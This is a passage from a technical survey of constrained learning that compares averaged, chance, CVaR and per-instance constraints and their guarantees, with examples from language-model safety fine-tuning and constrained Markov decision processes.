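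This reasoning requires a scale on which the size of a violation reflects its severity. On the log-odds scale of Safe RLHF, people would give responses with scores of 5 and 10 almost the same verdict, but at q = 4 the second response counts sixteen times as much. Capping the scores or converting them to probabilities before taking a norm avoids this. The 2-norm of 4.1 is in the same units as g, but the mean square of 16.81 is in squared units, so only the 2-norm can be compared directly with a limit on g.

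Violations of different constraints need a common scale before a norm can combine them meaningfully. Suppose a system exceeds a toxicity limit by 0.3 and a response-time limit by 400 milliseconds. The largest entry is 400, however serious the toxicity is. If the limits are 1 and 2,000 milliseconds, dividing each excess by its limit gives 0.3 and 0.2, so toxicity becomes the larger violation. Dividing by the limit is only a default. If one kind of violation does far more harm, the designer should explicitly give it a larger weight.

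A large q also makes the estimate noisier. Suppose a tester draws 100 prompts at random from the distribution in the running example. There is a 37 percent chance that the prompt with the violation of 40 never appears. If the test happens to include nine violations of 3 and nothing worse, the results are:

| Measure | True value | Estimate without the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 10% | 9% |
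| Average violation | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 2-norm | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| 4-norm | 12.65 | 1.64 |
| Worst case | 40 | 3 |

The measures that respond most to rare disasters are also the ones that a small test gets most wrong.

Values of q below 1 give the size of a violation less influence. In the running example, E[[g]+^q] is 0.67 at q = 1, 0.22 at q = 0.5 and 0.115 at q = 0.1. As q falls to zero, it approaches the violation rate, 0.10, because any positive number raised to a power near zero is close to 1. This works only without the final root, which would make the result fall to zero whenever some cases meet the limit. An advantage of the violation rate is that it stays the same under any change of scale that keeps positive scores positive and negative scores negative.

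The disadvantage of the violation rate is that a violation of 0.01 counts as much as one of 40. Hounie and colleagues reject a limit on the rate alone because it allows arbitrarily large violations as long as they are rare. They penalize the square of each allowance instead, which corresponds to q = 2. In their experiments on ranking search results, neither tightening an average constraint nor increasing a fixed penalty shortened the tail of large violations, which is a reason to measure the tail directly.

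Reporting several measures is safer than relying on one. Wiedemann and colleagues trained networks to learn a curve that must never slope downward, and recorded the violation rate, the mean violation and the largest violation on a fine grid of 10,000 points. Over 100 training runs, two of the methods had these averages:

| | Penalty | Augmented Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 0.60% | 0.48% |
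| Mean violation | 0.0000011 | 0.0000028 |
| Largest violation | 0.00032 | 0.00023 |
| Runs with no violation on the grid | 2 | 73 |

The augmented Lagrangian, which combines multipliers with a quadratic penalty, is better on every measure except the mean. But these figures are averages over runs, so they don't show how large the violations are in the runs that fail. All of the augmented Lagrangian's violations come from 27 runs, and the mean violation within those runs is about 0.00001, roughly nine times the mean in the penalty method's 98 failed runs. The augmented Lagrangian is the better choice for someone who can train several models and discard the failures, but the choice is harder for someone who gets only one attempt and can't check the result.

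The best exponent for reporting may not be the best one for training. For example, the earlier problem of minimizing (θ − 1)² with θ at most 0.5 can be changed by replacing the limit with a penalty of ρ · [θ − 0.5]+^q. With q = 1, any ρ of at least 1 gives θ = 0.5 exactly. With q = 2, the solution exceeds the limit by 0.5/(1 + ρ), which is 0.05 at ρ = 9 and 0.005 at ρ = 99. This happens because, just past the limit, the squared penalty rises more slowly than the objective falls, so a small violation always lowers the total. Wiedemann and colleagues use the linear penalty in their experiments and note that a quadratic one is generally exact only as its weight goes to infinity. A designer might reasonably train with q = 1 and report a 2-norm.

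### Which measure published guarantees use

Theorems about constrained learning often guarantee a small "constraint violation", but the term can refer to several of the measures above. Many of these theorems concern constrained Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step and must keep its expected total cost within a limit. In this setting, the positive part is often taken after the costs are added up. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024) defines violation as the positive part of the sum of the costs at every step, so a step with slack can offset a high-cost one. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) adds up expected costs over episodes before taking the positive part, so entire episodes can offset each other.

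Other results average over the iterations of training. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study a version of Safe RLHF without a fitted cost model. They require the expected harmlessness V to be at least b, and bound the positive part of b minus the average of V over T iterations. For one of their algorithms the bound has the order

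1/√T + L · √(log M / M) + γ^H / (1 − γ).

The first term shrinks with more training. The second comes from asking only M people to judge each comparison, where L measures how sensitive the estimates are to errors in their answers. The third comes from cutting off conversations after H steps, where γ is the factor that discounts each further step. All three can become small while the policy alternates between breaking the limit and staying well within it. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026), which deals with agents that cannot see the full state of their environment, also puts the average over iterations inside the positive part.

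Such alternation occurs in practice. Elenter and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether defendants would reoffend, with limits on how much its output could depend on race or gender. After the accuracy had settled, the model still violated at least one constraint in 85 percent of the iterations. A guarantee about the average over iterations applies to a system that picks one of the saved models at random for each prediction, which few people deploy and Elenter and colleagues call impractical. The guarantee may mean little for the last model alone.

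*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) bounds the positive part of the expected shortfall for one policy. Its proof shows how multipliers help to control violations. Suppose we know that

(loss of reward) + U · (violation) ≤ δ.

A policy can gain reward by violating the constraint, but the gain is at most λ* per unit of violation, where λ* is the optimal multiplier. The loss of reward is therefore at least −λ* · (violation), and substituting this gives

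violation ≤ δ / (U − λ*).

With λ* = 1, U = 3 and δ = 0.1, the violation is at most 0.05. The argument works only if the weight U is larger than λ*, since otherwise the gain from breaking the limit could offset the penalty. *Finite-Time Guarantees* uses a similar lemma with a weight of at least 2λ*.

A stricter definition takes the positive part for each episode and each constraint before summing, so a cautious episode can no longer offset a dangerous one. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) proves that this "strong" violation grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average violation per episode shrinks toward zero. But each episode's cost is still an expected value, so an episode's possible low-cost outcomes can still offset its high-cost ones.

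Guarantees for supervised learning vary just as much. In *AL-CoLe*, Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025) show that, with high probability, the average of each constraint exceeds its limit by no more than an error that shrinks as the training set grows. This bounds [E[g_i]]+ separately for every constraint but does not bound violations on individual inputs. *Everywhere Learning* bounds the violation rate, guaranteeing that, with high probability, at most a small fraction ε of cases break the limit. *Learning Samples Importance* proves a bound on the average violation E[[g]+], which takes the positive part before averaging.

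Bounding the violation rate is different from bounding the average violation. If every case exceeds its limit by 0.001, the average violation is only 0.001 but the violation rate is 100 percent. The rate is only 0.1 percent when one case in a thousand exceeds its limit by 1,000, but the average violation is then 1. *Everywhere Learning* assumes that losses lie between 0 and some maximum B. Under that assumption, if the limit is nonnegative, a violation rate of ε implies an average violation of at most εB. Even a very small average violation, however, does not imply a similar bound on the rate.

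None of these theorems bounds a norm across inputs with q above 1. For severe violations, the bound on E[[g]+] is the most useful of them, because we can apply the tail bound at q = 1 to it. If the average violation is at most 0.01, at most 1 percent of cases can exceed the limit by 1 or more, and at most 0.1 percent by 10 or more.

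## Choosing the form of the requirement

A limit on the average violation is one of five main forms of requirement a designer can choose from, and the same model can pass one and fail another.

| Form | Requirement | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected constraint | E[g] ≤ 0 | any violations that slack elsewhere offsets |
| Expected constraint for each group | E[g given group k] ≤ 0, for every k | violations that slack in the same group offsets |
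| Chance constraint | P(g > 0) ≤ δ | violations of any size in a fraction δ of cases |
| CVaR constraint | CVaR_δ(g) ≤ 0 | violations that slack offsets within the worst fraction δ of cases |
| Per-instance constraint | g ≤ 0 for almost every case | no violations, except with probability zero |

The designer chooses δ, which might be 0.1 or 0.001.

### Chance constraints and CVaR

A chance constraint limits the violation rate. Dhillon and colleagues point out that it is also an average constraint on a pass/fail score. If every violation scores 1 and every other case 0, the average score is the violation rate. If the limit is δ = 0.1, each compliant case scores 0.1 below it and each violation 0.9 above it, so nine compliant cases offset one violation. Making a compliant answer more cautious doesn't offset more violations, although it would under an expected constraint on g.

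CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average of g over the worst fraction δ of cases. At δ = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as δ shrinks it approaches the worst case. Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, use it to steer image generators and write it with the positive part. In the notation used here, their formula is

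CVaR_δ(g) = the smallest value, over all cutoffs η, of η + E[[g − η]+] / δ.

The best cutoff is the value at risk, the lowest score that at most a fraction δ of cases exceed. In the running example with δ = 0.5, this is −2. The nine violations of 3 exceed it by 5 each, and the violation of 40 exceeds it by 42. These excesses total 87, or 0.87 per prompt, so CVaR is −2 + 0.87/0.5 = −0.26.

Setting η = 0 in the formula shows that CVaR is at most E[[g]+]/δ, so the published bounds on the average violation also limit CVaR. For example, if the average violation is at most 0.01, the average of g over the worst tenth of cases is at most 0.1.

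When scores are tied at the value at risk, averaging all cases at or beyond it, a common shorthand for CVaR, can give the wrong answer. The worst 5 percent of the running example is five prompts, one at 40 and four at 3, and the formula with η correctly gives their average, 10.4. The shorthand includes all nine prompts at 3 and gives 6.7. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* works out the theory for distributions with jumps caused by ties like these.

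The hundred scores pass some of the tests and fail others:

| Requirement | Value in the running example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected constraint | average of −1.13 | passes |
| Chance constraint, δ = 10% | violation rate of 10% | passes |
| Chance constraint, δ = 5% | violation rate of 10% | fails |
| CVaR over the worst half | −0.26 | passes |
| CVaR over the worst tenth | 6.7 | fails |
| Per-instance constraint | worst case of 40 | fails |

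The worst tenth of the answers contains only violations. The worst half also includes forty harmless answers, whose 80 units of slack outweigh the 67 units of violation. This model would therefore pass a CVaR test for any δ of 43.5 percent or more. CVaR prevents slack from offsetting violations only when δ is no larger than the violation rate.

The result also depends on which cases the designer pools. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes the worst fraction of the responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts. This protects a user from a bad response drawn by chance, but easy prompts can still offset hard ones. In the running example each prompt has a single answer, so this measure would return the plain average of −1.13 for every δ. To find the prompt at 40, the designer has to pool prompts and responses before taking the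 worst fraction.

### Which forms imply which

The per-instance constraint implies all the others. If g is at most zero in almost every case, the violation rate is zero and no average over any set of cases can be positive. Four more implications hold:

- **A CVaR constraint implies the chance constraint with the same δ.** If more than a fraction δ of cases were violations, the worst fraction δ would consist entirely of violations and its average would be positive. *A Stochastic Primal-Dual Method for Optimization with Conditional Value at Risk Constraints* (2019) notes that this is true for any random variable.
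- **A CVaR constraint implies the expected constraint.** If the worst cases average at most zero, the mildest of them is at most zero. All the remaining cases are no worse than that one, so the overall average is at most zero as well.
- **A CVaR constraint implies the group constraint for every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of cases.** A group with share p cannot have a higher average than the worst fraction p of all cases, and that average is at most CVaR_δ when p is at least δ.
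- **Group constraints imply the expected constraint** if every case belongs to exactly one group, because the overall average is a weighted average of the group averages.

A CVaR constraint over the worst 5 percent is useful because it limits the average for every group that makes up 5 percent of users, even if nobody has identified the group or logged who belongs to it.

None of these implications holds in reverse. For instance, the running example meets the chance constraint at 10 percent but not the CVaR constraint at 10 percent. Expected and chance constraints do not imply each other. The example meets the expected constraint but fails the chance constraint at δ = 5 percent. If its worst violation rose from 40 to 154, the average would become positive and the expected constraint would fail, but the violation rate would stay at 10 percent, so the example would still meet the 10 percent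 chance constraint.

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that limiting an average only loosely limits how often violations occur, even when no case has a negative score. Suppose the average deterioration in safety is at most μ, and deterioration above τ is unacceptable. Any fraction α of cases can then exceed τ, as long as ατ is less than μ. The proof puts a fraction α of cases just above τ and the rest at zero. If μ is 0.05 and τ is 0.1, any fraction of prompts below one half could exceed the threshold. Markov's inequality gives an upper bound of one half, so no better general bound exists.

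Stricter forms cost more. The small problem from the first section, which minimizes (θ − 1)² subject to θ ≤ x with x uniform between 0 and 1, gives each form a price:

| Requirement | Best θ | Objective | Inputs over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Expected, separately for x below and above 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 25% |
| Chance, δ = 10% | 0.10 | 0.81 | 10% |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 0.05 | 0.90 | 5% |
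| Per-instance | 0 | 1.00 | 0% |

The CVaR constraint leaves only half as many inputs over the limit as the chance constraint allows, and its objective is worse. But engineers often substitute CVaR for a chance constraint because it is easier to optimize. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) describes it as the tightest convex substitute that still guarantees the chance constraint. According to *Event Constrained Programming* (2025), the substitute is often overly conservative in practice and gives much worse objective values than solving the chance constraint directly. The guarantee requires the true CVaR, and *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) warns that an estimate from a sample may not be safe.

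### When an average is enough

An expected constraint works like a budget. Suppose a customer service agent handles 100,000 conversations a month and sometimes grants refunds that it shouldn't. If the company can absorb $20,000 in losses a month, it can limit the average loss to 20 cents per conversation. One mistaken $50 refund in every 250 conversations would exactly meet that limit. Only the total affects the company's accounts, so it doesn't matter which conversation went wrong, and the company can often recover the money. Electricity use and reviewers' working hours can be budgeted in a similar way.

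An average constraint makes sense only when slack on one input can offset a violation on another. A dollar the agent doesn't lose today can cover a loss tomorrow. Extra caution in an already harmless answer has no such value, so it shouldn't offset a harmful answer elsewhere. When harms add up but slack has no value, the designer can limit the average violation E[[g]+] instead.

The budget also has to belong to one party, because a low average may not help the people who bear most of the losses. Constraints for each group help, and they would catch both failures of the medical assistant described earlier. But they only protect groups that the designer has named, and slack can still offset violations within each group. In the running example, a group of 20 prompts that included all ten violations would have an average of 2.35 and fail, while a group of 50 that included them would have an average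 of −0.26 and pass.

Averages fail most clearly when a single event is irreversible. Liang and Yu give the example of robot motion planning, where a planner can perform well on average but occasionally produce a dangerous trajectory. If the robot injures someone, the extra distance it kept from people on other runs does not undo the injury.

An average also fails when an adversary picks the input. The running example's average of −1.13 assumes that all hundred prompts are equally likely. An attacker who has found the worst prompt will send only that one, which raises the average to 40. A chance constraint has the same weakness, since the attacker can make a 1 percent event happen every time.

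If the model samples its answers, an attacker can also repeat the same request. If the model refuses 95 percent of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 times will get at least one answer with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. With 60 tries, the probability is 95 percent.

Heavy use has a similar effect without any attacker. Suppose an assistant answers a million prompts a day and each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being catastrophic, with g = 40. If every other answer has g = −2, the average is −1.99996, which looks almost perfect. The probability of at least one catastrophe in n independent answers is 1 − (1 − p)^n:

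| Period | Answers | Probability of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 million | 63% |
| One week | 7 million | 99.9% |

To keep the probability below 1 percent for a whole year, p would have to be about 1 in 36 billion. The tolerated rate therefore has to be based on the expected amount of use. Real forecasts are harder because nobody knows p in advance.

### Limiting how often or how badly

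A chance constraint suits failures that are about equally bad whatever their score, such as a missed deadline. It also suits scores whose size means little, because rescaling them leaves the violation rate unchanged. CVaR depends on the size of the scores, as *Tightening CVaR Approximations via Scenario-Wise Scaling for Chance-Constrained Programming* (2026) points out. In the running example, doubling the size of the ten violations would raise CVaR over the worst half from −0.26 to 1.08, so the model would fail. If the scores came from a harm model with an arbitrary scale, that failure might reflect the scale more than the harm.

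The same property is the main objection to chance constraints and the reason Hounie and colleagues reject them. The running example would still pass at δ = 10 percent if its worst violation grew from 40 to 4,000. Training can make this worse because the constraint does not limit the size of violations within the tolerated fraction.

Bank regulation moved from a chance constraint to CVaR. A limit on value at risk is a chance constraint, since value at risk is at most zero exactly when at most a fraction δ of cases are violations. The Basel Committee (2016), which sets international standards for banks, replaced value at risk with expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, to capture "tail risk". Its later *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* replaced the 2016 version and kept expected shortfall.

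In practice, training to a chance constraint often limits the size of violations anyway. A count of violations jumps from 0 to 1 and gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a ramp that is never below the count. Let Δ be the amount by which fine-tuning raises the model's loss on a known safe response, and let the requirement be that Δ exceeds 0.1 for at most 5 percent of safety examples. With the settings in their main experiments, the ramp is

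max(1 + 10 · (Δ − 0.1), 0) = 10 · [Δ]+.

The average of [Δ]+/0.1 must be at most 0.05, so the average of [Δ]+ must be at most 0.005. By Markov's inequality, this limit on the average violation implies the 5 percent chance constraint. A single very large deterioration would use up the 0.005 allowance, even though the original chance constraint would have permitted it.

Their experiments also show what such a requirement can cost. They fine-tuned models on data in which half the examples were harmful, and counted a response as harmful if a classifier gave at least one category of harm a probability above 0.4. These are the results for Qwen-3.5-4B, a small language model, when the other half of the data was school mathematics:

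| | Harmful responses | Accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before this fine-tuning | 35% | 17% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64% | 63% |
| With the chance constraint | 36% | 27% |

The constraint kept harm near its starting level but removed about four-fifths of the improvement in mathematics. On a task of classifying film reviews, it lowered accuracy by less than two points. The threshold in these experiments is relative to the model's own starting point, so even a strict limit on how many cases get worse doesn't make an unsafe model safe. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 79 percent of the test prompts beforehand and to between 78 and 79 percent afterward.

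A chance constraint over all inputs also allows some inputs to fail every time. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) instead sets a limit for each input and lets the system abstain when it cannot meet that limit. The paper explains that filtering by confidence is not enough, because a model that hallucinates in 10 percent of its answers could assign the same confidence to all of them. That confidence can be perfectly calibrated, yet no cutoff would bring the rate below 10 percent.

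CVaR is the better choice when some violations are unavoidable, their severity varies, and the score reflects that severity. The designer still has to choose the fraction δ. Liu and colleagues recommend a small δ for medical advice, legal assistance and disaster management, where even a small chance of severe harm may be unacceptable. For casual conversation and creative writing, they suggest a larger δ, which makes CVaR behave more like an average, because too much caution makes answers less helpful or less varied. They think no single value works everywhere, so they train one model that takes δ as an input and can use a different value in each application. For safety, the operator should probably control δ, since a user who wants harmful answers would choose the most lenient value.

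CVaR dilutes events much rarer than δ, because it multiplies their weight by only 1/δ. A violation of 40 that occurs once in ten thousand cases adds only 0.04 to the average of the worst tenth. If a designer gives forbidden outcomes an infinite penalty, any positive probability of one makes CVaR infinite, so it is the same for a system that fails often and one that almost never does. *CC-VPSTO* (2024), a paper on robot motion planning, shows that when penalties are only 0 or 1, limiting CVaR is the same as imposing a stricter chance constraint. If the violation rate p is at most 0.1, the average of the worst tenth is 10p, so a CVaR limit of 0.5 requires p to be at most 0.05.

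A designer who doesn't want to pick a single δ can use stochastic dominance to compare the model's whole cost distribution with a reference model's, as Chittepu and colleagues do.

### The case against per-instance constraints

A per-instance constraint is the natural requirement when even one violation is too many, and it never lets safety for one person offset harm to another. But it may be impossible to meet. Suppose a training set contains the same question twice, once labeled dangerous and once labeled safe. The model would have to refuse at least 95 percent of the time to satisfy the first label and at most 5 percent of the time to satisfy the second, which no model can do. If the other 10,000 questions had consistent labels, the contradiction would barely affect an average constraint.

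Even when a solution exists, one bad label can determine it. Suppose the small problem has 1,000 training values of x spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The best θ is 0.5, with an objective of 0.25. If someone enters one value as 0 by mistake, θ has to drop to 0 and the objective rises to 1. Under the average constraint, the same mistake would lower θ only from 0.75 to about 0.749. A chance constraint with δ = 1 percent would also be safe from it, because the mistaken value could be one of the ten that training may ignore.

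Boero and colleagues show a similar effect with a curve fitted to noisy samples of a sine wave. Requiring the curve to pass within a fixed distance of every sample made it follow the noise. When they capped the multipliers, which relaxes the constraint at a small fraction of samples, the curve became smoother and generalized better.

In a language model, following the noise can lead to needless refusals. Dhillon and colleagues mention models that refuse to explain how to "kill" a process in Unix, which just means stopping a program. If a data set labels one such question dangerous, a per-instance constraint forces the model to refuse it, and the model will probably refuse similar questions too. Hounie and colleagues include an upper limit on refusals for safe prompts, which counteracts this but adds constraints that can conflict with the others.

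Another difficulty is that a model can meet the constraint on every example in a finite training set and still violate it on new inputs. With 999 random values of x, training sets θ to the smallest one, which is about 0.001 on average. Roughly one new input in a thousand will then fall below θ and break the limit, so training achieves only a chance constraint for new inputs.

### The argument over averages in L3Ms

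In their 2024 work on L3Ms, language models fine-tuned under constraints, Dhillon and colleagues wrote out the average, chance and per-instance versions of their requirement and kept the average. Their main reason was that the per-instance version is "difficult to achieve in practice, especially when the data distribution is unknown". They added that a chance constraint can be written as an average one and that similar arguments extend to the other types.

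The choice is also easier to defend given their purpose, which was to adapt models to different applications, for example by controlling the length of responses. In one experiment, the length had to average between 87.5 and 100 tokens, and the trained model averaged 92.7. An average is the right test for controlling computing costs, but not for ensuring that each response fits in a box on a screen, because a model that alternated between 10 and 175 tokens would average 92.5 and pass without ever producing a response in the range.

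In a 2026 reply, Boero and colleagues argue that an expected constraint gives no guarantee about how often violations occur or how large they are. They accept that the distribution is unknown and ask what training can learn from samples. They don't settle for a chance constraint because, in their view, it suits problems such as choosing investments, where the plan allows a small probability of failure, whereas a learned model should meet its requirements throughout the data.

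Hounie and colleagues tested whether per-instance constraints are practical for small language models. They compared results by the average constraint value over the worst 5 percent of test cases and by the average objective. Lower is better for both.

| Task | Worst 5%, average constraint | Worst 5%, per-instance | Objective, average constraint | Objective, per-instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking search results | 120 | 2.4 | 42 | 8.2 |
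| Choosing when to use tools | 18 | 9.4 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Refusing unsafe requests | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The per-instance method had a much smaller tail in all three tasks. Hounie and colleagues say it also had a better objective value in all three, but for tool use the average constraint gave a slightly better value, by less than the variation between runs.

Per-instance constraints also preserved more of the model's usefulness in safety training. The per-instance model refused all the unsafe test prompts, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5 percent. The other methods' win rates fell by 9 percent when they reached the same refusal rate.

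The per-instance constraint worsened the objective less, although it is stricter. At the same limit, the best model under an average constraint does at least as well on the objective as the best model under a per-instance constraint, because every model that meets the per-instance constraint also meets the average one. But to reach full refusal with a single multiplier, training has to continue until the model refuses the hardest prompts, and by then it has strengthened refusal on the easy ones much more than necessary. Separate multipliers let training concentrate on the hard prompts.

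These results counter the claim that per-instance training is impractical, at least for small models, but they do not show that the trained models meet a per-instance constraint. The worst 5 percent still had positive values on new data, and the guarantee in *Everywhere Learning* allows a small fraction of cases to break the limit. Hounie and colleagues also relax individual constraints, with a penalty, when the limits are too restrictive. Per-instance constraints therefore seem worth using as a training target even when the designer can defend only a chance constraint afterward.

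### A decision procedure

One system usually needs more than one form. An assistant might have an average limit on computing cost, a chance constraint on rude answers and a per-instance ban on revealing passwords. For each harm separately, the designer can work through these steps:

1. **Ask whether a single event would be unacceptable.** If the harm is irreversible or an adversary can choose the input, write a per-instance constraint. A model that samples from every possible text cannot meet it alone, so plan for a filter or another control outside the model.
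2. **If some risk has to remain, derive δ from use.** Divide the number of events that would be tolerable over a period by the number of uses expected in that period. One tolerable event in 10 million uses means a δ of one in 10 million. For an adversary, count repeated attempts on the worst known input instead of ordinary traffic.
3. **Use an expected constraint if only the total matters.** The harms should add up, someone should be able to repair them, and one party should bear the cost. If slack has no real value, limit the average violation E[[g]+] instead.
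4. **If it matters who is harmed, add a constraint for each known group.** For groups that the data does not identify, use a CVaR constraint with δ no larger than the share of the smallest group that needs protection.
5. **For the remaining harms, check whether the score reflects severity.** If a violation of 40 really is much worse than one of 3, use CVaR. If only the sign of the score is reliable, use a chance constraint, and inspect the worst violations separately.
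6. **Test the requirement on labeled data before training to it.** Find the cases that make it hardest to meet and correct any wrong labels. Measure needless refusals at the same time. If the requirement is still impossible, write down which cases may exceed the limit and by how much, so that anyone relying on the system can see the exception.

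## Constraints on agents: steps, episodes and tasks

The requirements so far apply to one answer at a time. An agent such as a delivery robot takes hundreds of actions in a row, repeats the job many times while it learns, and may later face a job it has never seen. A constraint on an agent can therefore also be averaged over steps, episodes or tasks.

### The constrained Markov decision process

At each step h of an episode, the agent is in a state s_h and picks an action a_h. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Each action brings a reward r and a cost c. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent looks for a policy π that maximizes the expected total reward while keeping the expected total cost within a limit b:

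maximize E[r(s_1, a_1) + … + r(s_H, a_H)]

subject to E[c(s_1, a_1) + … + c(s_H, a_H)] ≤ b.

Some papers have no last step H and instead shrink each later reward and cost by a factor γ per step.

This form is popular because it is easy to compute with. The expected total cost depends only on how often the agent takes each action in each state. If the agent knows the environment, it can find the best frequencies by solving a linear program, which computers do reliably. The best policy may have to choose at random, like the driver who flips a coin between two paths.

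The constraint already averages in two ways. It sums over the steps of a run, so a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps treats a robot that incurs 0.025 at every step the same as one that incurs 25 in a single collision. It also averages over runs, so runs below the limit can offset runs above it.

### Violations that cancel between episodes

An agent that learns in an unknown environment changes its policy from one episode to the next. Let g_k be the expected total cost of the policy in episode k, minus the limit. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, define two totals over K episodes:

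ordinary sum = g_1 + … + g_K

sum of positive parts = [g_1]+ + … + [g_K]+.

If the violations alternate between +1 and −1 and K is even, they cancel and sum to 0, while their positive parts sum to K/2. Efroni and colleagues call this "error cancellations".

Regret can also cancel across episodes. It is the amount by which an agent's reward falls short of what the best policy within the limit would earn. A policy that breaks the limit can earn more than that, and its negative regret then offsets positive regret from other episodes. Many papers therefore count only the positive part of each episode's regret and call the total "strong" regret, to match the "strong" violation mentioned earlier.

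A useful bound grows more slowly than K, so the average per episode shrinks toward zero. If the sum of positive parts is at most B, then at most B/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. A bound on the ordinary sum does not guarantee this, because episodes below the limit can offset those above it.

Efroni and colleagues analyzed four algorithms. Two of them solve a linear program in every episode, and their sums of positive parts grow like √K. The other two use multipliers, which takes less computation, but the proofs bound only their ordinary sums, in which slack in some episodes can cancel violations in others. Efroni and colleagues left open whether the sum of positive parts could be bounded for multiplier methods too. This mattered because most practical methods for training safe agents use multipliers, usually in a primal-dual form that alternates between updating the policy and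 updating the multipliers.

### Why multipliers make an agent swing

Suppose an agent has a cautious policy with a reward of 0 and a cost 1 unit below the limit, and a risky policy with a reward of 1 and a cost 1 unit above it. If the limit applies to expected cost, the agent does best by flipping a fair coin to choose between them, for an expected reward of 0.5. The cautious policy's unused unit of cost then cancels the risky policy's excess in the average.

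With a multiplier λ, the cautious policy scores λ and the risky one scores 1 − λ, so the agent chooses the risky policy whenever λ is below 0.5. If λ starts at 0.45 and changes by 0.1 times the violation after each episode, the agent first follows the risky policy and λ rises to 0.55. It then follows the cautious policy, λ falls back to 0.45, and the cycle repeats forever. The average reward is 0.5 and the average violation is 0, the same as for the coin flip, but every second episode exceeds the limit by 1.

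Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) observed such swings in simulation in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*. They used a random environment with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, and made the constraint conflict with the reward. The standard primal-dual method kept violating the constraint for as long as they ran it, and adjusting the learning rate changed the speed of the swings but not their size. Yet the standard method did better than their new one when judged by ordinary sums.

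### The answers since 2020

*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) gave a partial answer with an augmented Lagrangian method, for which both sums of positive parts grow like √K. The user must supply a policy that stays strictly below the limit and a lower bound on its slack. For a race car, the policy could be to drive very slowly in the middle of the track. The agent first runs this safe policy for a phase that gets longer as the slack gets smaller. It then solves a harder optimization problem in each episode than ordinary planning requires.

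The 2024 method is a true primal-dual algorithm that damps the swings with two extra terms of weight τ. One rewards the policy for being random, and the other pulls the multiplier toward zero. In the small example with τ = 0.1, the agent shifts its probabilities smoothly around λ = 0.5 instead of jumping between policies. If the multiplier moves in small enough steps, the agent settles into choosing the risky policy about 52.5 percent of the time, which leaves a constant violation of about 0.05. A smaller τ would reduce this violation but slow the learning. With the best trade-off that Müller and colleagues could prove, both sums grow like K^0.93.

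The proof requires only that some policy stays strictly below the limit, and the agent does not have to know which one. But in the theorem, the step size and the cap on the multipliers depend on how far below the limit that policy stays, so a user who wants the guarantee needs some idea of this margin. The simulations used settings found by trial and error because the benefit takes many episodes to appear with the theoretical settings.

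For a million episodes, K^0.93 is about 380,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. A bound of that size would allow 760,000 episodes to exceed the limit by 0.5 or more, while a √K bound would allow 2,000.

*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* obtains the √K bound mentioned earlier by using a multiplier that takes only two values. The multiplier is zero when an optimistic estimate puts the policy's cost within the limit, and (L + 1)/ρ otherwise. Here L is the number of steps, and ρ, which the user has to supply, is the largest margin by which any policy can stay within the limit. The nonzero value is high enough that no policy can gain by breaking the limit.

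Another approach is to aim below the limit. In the small example, a safety margin of 0.05 would exactly remove the violation that the damping leaves. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) starts with a large margin and shrinks it as the agent learns. Earlier methods also used margins, but their proofs let episodes below the limit offset violations in others. Positive parts don't allow this offsetting, so the margin has to shrink no faster than the learning errors it covers. The sum of positive parts then stays nearly constant, growing at most with powers of log K.

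The method gives up reward in exchange. Its strong regret over K episodes grows like K^(5/6), or about 100,000 over a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for a √K method. Zuo and colleagues also prove that the latest policy approaches the optimum, a guarantee that the √K results for multiplier methods do not include.

All of these multiplier methods assume that some policy leaves slack in every constraint. Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*. Their algorithm optimizes the visit frequencies directly instead of using multipliers. They still bound the sum of positive parts by √K if the costs come from a fixed distribution. They bound only the ordinary sum if an adversary can change the constraints between episodes, and in that case they compare the agent's reward with a fraction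 of the best possible reward.

| Method | Regret | Sum of positive violations | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programs | √K | √K | some policy meets the limit |
| Efroni and colleagues, multipliers | √K, ordinary sum | no bound (ordinary sum: √K) | some policy leaves slack |
| Müller and colleagues, 2023 | √K | √K | a known policy with slack |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | K^0.93 | K^0.93 | some policy leaves slack |
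| *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation* | √K | √K | the largest margin, ρ |
| Zuo and colleagues | K^(5/6) | nearly constant | some policy leaves slack |
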